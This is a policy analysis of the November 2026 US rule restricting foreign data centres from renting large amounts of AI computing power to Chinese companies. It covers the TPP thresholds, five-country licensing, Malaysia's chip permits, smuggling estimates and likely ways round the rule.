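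In 2024, Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million by November 2026. Smugglers were evidently not meeting demand, but demand had also grown, so the number of chips they had already delivered can't be inferred from the price.

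### Data that would narrow the range

A full inventory of Megaspeed's chips would settle a case that accounts for 39% of the alleged smuggling in Epoch's total, and evidence at a Super Micro trial could settle another half of that total. Neither would narrow Epoch's estimate much, because Epoch would still have to divide the total by the share of smuggling that is detected, which is unknown.

A random sample would avoid that problem. BIS could pick 1,000 serial numbers from the sales records for a region and ask the owners to prove where the chips are. If owners could not do so for 100 of the chips, the share of missing chips in the whole region would probably be between 8% and 12%. Investigators would still have to find out how many of the missing chips had gone to China, and how many were broken or had been lawfully resold. Grunewald and Fist propose two measures that would make this easier: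 a duty to notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership, and software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could provide part of that software.

Estimates of rented compute lack customer lists, which operators already have. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported in August that a US agency was mapping how Chinese firms rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk wants cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024. It also wants Nvidia to tell the government who uses the chips held by cloud companies in Southeast Asia. Even one yearly total from each large operator, without customer names, would replace much of the guesswork in current estimates.

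## How governments have responded: the US rule of November 2026 and Malaysia's permits

Rented chips supplied perhaps a fifth of China's AI computing power when the United States moved to restrict them. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required data centres abroad to have an American licence to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Sellers also need a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Malaysia requires permits for AI chips that leave the country and plans to make data centres report the chips they import.

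### How a rule about goods reaches a rental

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. Anyone who sends advanced chips or servers to a data centre needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The section does not ban renting computing power as such. It applies in every foreign country, including close allies such as Japan. The bureau will review applications case by case.

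The operator may also need a licence, even if it never ships anything. The export regulations define "transfer" to include a change in who uses an item, or what it is used for, within one foreign country. An operator in Jakarta that takes on a large Chinese customer can therefore transfer its chips, in the legal sense, without moving them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this applies even if the operator had no part in the original export.

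The section also covers access through intermediaries, so Tencent's use of a Tokyo intermediary, for example, would not avoid the licence requirement. According to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also reaches customers who train or provide models for companies in the restricted countries. It would cover a Singapore start-up that rents chips to train a model for a company in Shenzhen.

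The section does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported (National Law Review, 2026). A Chinese company can still rent those data centres.

### What 12 million TPP buys

"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). BIS did not convert this into numbers of machines, but National Law Review did:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
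|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2.59 million | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3.89 million | 4 |

The last row is debatable because it depends on how TPP is calculated. Nvidia's performance figures for the whole GB300 rack give 4.32 million TPP, which would put a customer with three racks just over the threshold, while the calculation used in the table would put the same customer just under it. A customer with Vera Rubin racks would pass the threshold at two.

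The threshold is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each buyer obtain each year without a full licence. It also won't loosen as chips improve, unlike BIS's 10-megawatt guideline.

All the rentals that reporters have described in detail are well above it:

| Rental | Chips | TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,304 B200s | 83 million | 7 |
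| Tencent, Osaka | 5,000 B200s | 180 million | 15 |
| Tencent, Sydney (first stage) | 10,000 B300s | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 |

BIS counts "linked data centres" together, so an operator cannot stay below 12 million simply by spreading a customer over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough for sites to be counted together. This could cause trouble for ordinary cloud companies, which often manage all their sites through one system. The firm suggests they consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

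### The customer's customers

The licence requirement again depends on "knowledge". Under the earlier rules, an exporter that had asked few questions could argue that it did not know who was renting the chips. Now it must be able to show BIS the data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

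Datasection's chief executive was evasive with reporters about Tencent. If he were equally evasive with a server maker, the server maker would now have a good reason not to ship.

The checks have to cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in China, Macau or another D:5 country. According to National Law Review, BIS wants to stop companies avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Megaspeed's separation from 7Road in 2023 seems to be the sort of change it has in mind. The checks are broader than the licence requirement, which depends on where a company is headquartered. A Singapore company with a 20% Chinese shareholder would have to disclose the shareholder, but that stake alone would not make it a restricted customer. It is still unclear how the rule treats a company with a Singaporean owner on paper and a Chinese customer paying for everything, though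 the customer's own use of the chips would count if it passed 12 million TPP.

Sellers who don't need a licence must tell the buyer that it will need one if it later provides that much computing power to restricted companies. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) lists this notice among the rule's new duties for suppliers. A buyer that has received the notice would struggle to claim that it didn't know about the rule.

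### Existing services and recommender systems

Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". They must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it, so a slow decision by BIS could force an operator to choose between cutting off a customer and losing access to new chips. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that the rule leaves open which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. Aolani, for example, may have been serving ByteDance before the rule with only part of the 36,000 chips it plans to install.

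BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products, videos or posts each user sees. It argues that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could benefit ByteDance, whose apps depend on such systems, and Alibaba's online shops.

But the operator has to notify BIS, and the customer may use the computing power only for the exempt purpose, according to another article in National Law Review (2026). The customer's use is hard to check from outside, because the same accelerators can train both recommender systems and language models. An operator relying on the exemption would probably need a separate cluster and some way of checking what ran on it.

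### Licences for five countries

The second main part of the rule requires sellers to get a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who rents the chips, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. BIS will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement, so an honest Malaysian buyer could lose a licence because of its government's failings.

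Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. According to National Law Review, the reports must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The list does not include serial numbers, which inspectors would need to match a particular machine to its sale.

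The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. Microsoft can bring chips into Johor without waiting for a licence, while Indosat and Aolani must apply for one. The exemption covers only this part of the rule, so an American company still needs a licence to rent large amounts of computing power in Malaysia to a Chinese customer.

The United Arab Emirates has a separate arrangement. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security approved the country's government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence, according to its *News and Updates* page. Shipments there now need a licence unless they involve only preapproved companies (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

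### An operator with two sites and three customers

Suppose an invented Malaysian company has 600 H100s in Johor and 2,500 in Osaka, and three customers:

| Customer | Site | H100s rented | TPP | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company | Johor | 400 | 6.3 million | Yes |
| Malaysian start-up training a model for a Shanghai company | Osaka | 450 | 7.1 million | Yes |
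| German carmaker | Osaka | 2,000 | 31.7 million | No |

If the two sites are linked, the restricted total is 13.5 million TPP and the operator needs a licence. It could get back under the 12 million threshold by withdrawing 93 chips from the first two customers. If the sites are separate, each is well below the threshold. The German customer does not affect the total, but the operator still has to check who owns that customer.

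This assumes that BIS adds restricted customers together. If it counted each one separately, neither would come near 12 million. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another, so a cautious operator would add them together.

Even if the sites were separated, exports to the Johor site would need a licence under BIS's "more than half" test, because the Beijing company's subsidiary uses two thirds of that site. The start-up uses only 18% of the Osaka site.

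Under the new section, the operator could also leave out the subsidiary's 400 chips if they were used only to recommend videos and the operator had notified BIS. The restricted total would then fall to 7.1 million even if the sites were linked.

If the operator wants more servers for Johor, the seller needs a licence whoever the customers are, because the operator is not American. The seller may not need one for Osaka, but it has to ask about the customers at both sites if the sites are linked. If the operator keeps the start-up's Shanghai client secret, the sale could fall through.

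### Was renting already illegal?

BIS presents the new section as a "logical extension of existing controls", but also argues that some rentals already broke the rules. That argument depends on a disputed phrase in an October 2023 rule, which required a licence to send advanced chips to another country "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS says chips can be "for" a Chinese company that never owns them if that company is the main user of the data centre.

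National Law Review mocks this as a retroactive ban that nobody noticed at the time. The 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting, and companies could point to BIS's 2009 advice on cloud computing. BIS also asked in 2023 whether it should address rentals, which would have been odd if it had just restricted the largest ones. WilmerHale adds that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to change the law. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past rentals "contestable".

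BIS's reading is defensible, though, and it fits the stated purpose of the headquarters test. If an operator buys 5,000 chips because Tencent has agreed to use all of them, it is natural to say the chips are for Tencent. The argument is much weaker for a general cloud company that bought its chips first and later found a Chinese customer wanted half of them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the government was divided over issuing the rule. It also means BIS has to defend an account of its own past policy drafted by other agencies.

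The claim affects BIS's legal position as well as old contracts. If the rule only extends existing controls on goods, BIS can say it needs no new powers from Congress, but if it regulates a service for the first time, an operator might persuade a court that BIS had exceeded its powers. An operator that applies for a licence within the 90 days also has to describe the service it already provides, and if one Chinese customer has more than half of the site, that description could be evidence of a past violation. Some operators may prefer to drop the customer quietly instead.

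### The measures around the rule

BIS had already confirmed in its guidance of 31 May 2026 that the headquarters test still applied to Chinese-owned companies abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* lists Singapore, the UAE and Malaysia among the places where a Chinese-owned buyer still needs a licence.

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the guidance's assurance about chips already in use covered only operators whose activities were otherwise consistent with the export rules. An operator with a large Chinese tenant could easily have taken the assurance as permission, but whether renting to such a tenant is consistent with the rules is disputed.

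According to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*, BIS has prolonged the suspension of the affiliates rule, which would extend Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026.

For advanced chips, the suspension makes little difference to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, because the headquarters test covers them anyway. It matters more for a company like Megaspeed, which has a Singaporean owner on paper. If the rule had been in force and Megaspeed owned at least half of its Indonesian subsidiary, the November listing would have covered the subsidiary too.

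The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question of authority, but the Senate has not passed it. The House did so in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. An act of Congress would be harder to challenge in court than an interim rule, and a later administration could not simply withdraw it.

Nvidia's own limits fit the old rules better than the new ones. It reportedly allows Chinese companies to rent up to 49% of a site's computing power. At a site with 10,000 B200s, that would be 176 million TPP, about 15 times the new threshold. Nvidia's cap is stricter than the threshold only at sites with fewer than about 680 B200s.

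### Malaysia's permits and disclosure plan

Malaysia acted earlier, but it regulated shipments of chips rather than their rental. Its trade ministry announced on 14 July 2025 that anyone exporting, transhipping or sending high-performance American AI chips through the country would need a permit. The ministry relied on a clause of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that requires companies to give at least 30 days' notice before exporting unlisted goods that they know or suspect will be misused.

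The permits made it an offence under Malaysian law to send AI chips on without telling the authorities. It was also sensible to include goods in transit, which may otherwise pass through a free zone with little paperwork.

Malaysia's permit system works only on exporters who apply or get caught. Gigabyte shipped its GB300 rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, after Malaysia began requiring permits, and the rack ended up in Shanghai. But Malaysian customs stopped 30 AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October 2026. The permits do not apply to a chip that stays in Johor and is used remotely by a customer in Beijing.

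Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two figures could help show whether a company was running the chips it had imported. A company that had imported 10,000 H100s would need at least 7 megawatts to run them, before cooling. If its data centres drew only 3 megawatts, most of the chips would have to be in storage, switched off or somewhere else, and inspectors would have reason to ask where they were. If the government had had such figures for Megaspeed, it might have noticed the gap in the company's inventory a year earlier.

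The plan would not reveal who rents the chips unless the government also asked for customers' names. Malaysia has mixed incentives, since Chinese demand pays for many of its data centres. But BIS has threatened import restrictions and stricter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion, and better controls in Malaysia would improve its buyers' chances of getting American licences.

### Moonshot's cancelled contract

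Moonshot has withdrawn from a $150 million deal to use B300 chips in an Indonesian data centre. The Jakarta Post repeats a report by The Information, which cited two people with direct knowledge of the contract. Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the price (some $75 million) in advance, whereas customers usually pay around 15%. At the price per chip in Tencent's Osaka contract, $150 million would rent roughly 1,800 chips, with about eight times the threshold TPP.

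The deal was especially vulnerable because the cluster was not due to start operating until 2027 at the earliest. It was therefore unlikely to count as an existing service, which would have had 90 days to get a licence. Unless the operator was American or already had the chips, it would have needed one licence because of where the chips were going and another because of who would use them. The White House's accusations against Moonshot in July would probably have weakened an application.

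One cancellation is little evidence of what the large Chinese companies will do. The Moonshot contract was worth about 6% as much as the equipment Aolani planned to install for ByteDance. Operators with chips already running for Chinese tenants have until February to decide, and the effect is likely to appear first in new projects.

### Ways round the rule and what it may cost

The threshold applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, not to each Chinese company. A developer could therefore rent 757 H100s from one operator, 757 from the next and so on without any operator needing a licence under the new section. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Even one cluster of 757 H100s is useful, since it could do the same amount of work in about five months.

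Splitting is much less practical for training the largest models. Matching 100,000 H100s would take 133 operators, with separate contracts and slow links between them. If the customer joined the clusters into a single training run, BIS might also argue that they had become linked data centres, though the definition seems to be about how operators run their sites. The threshold is a better barrier to training a leading model than to serving one to millions of users, because each copy of a finished model needs only a few servers and the copies don't have to communicate.

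Enforcement is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. BIS cannot inspect foreign data centres at will, and had only a handful of officers in the region in 2025. Tenants can hide behind new companies, as buyers already do, and an exporter with no reason to doubt a false customer list would accept it.

BIS does control future shipments, so an operator that breaks the rule could lose access to new Nvidia chips. That might put a company out of business if its customers expect the latest generation. The threat is weaker against an operator that already has all the chips it wants, or one whose owners set it up for a single Chinese tenant and are willing to abandon it.

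The rule may also push some Chinese companies from renting chips to smuggling them. Until November, a developer could rent Blackwell chips under a contract that most lawyers considered legal, so it had less reason to pay several times the normal price on the black market. Higher prices would also encourage smugglers to take more risks. The licences for five countries could offset this by making it harder to get chips into Southeast Asia.

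Huawei could gain if Chinese developers who lose rented Nvidia chips buy its Ascend chips instead. It has few to spare in the short run, so most of the lost computing power would not be replaced. The longer-term risk is more serious, because guaranteed customers and revenue would help Huawei expand production and improve its software. Washington has left Chinese companies one lawful alternative. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell them H200s for use in China, provided the sales do not reduce supply to American customers. It is a little strange that the United States might approve the sale of 1,000 H200s to a company in Shanghai while requiring a licence for the same company to rent them in Johor, where Washington could cut off access later.
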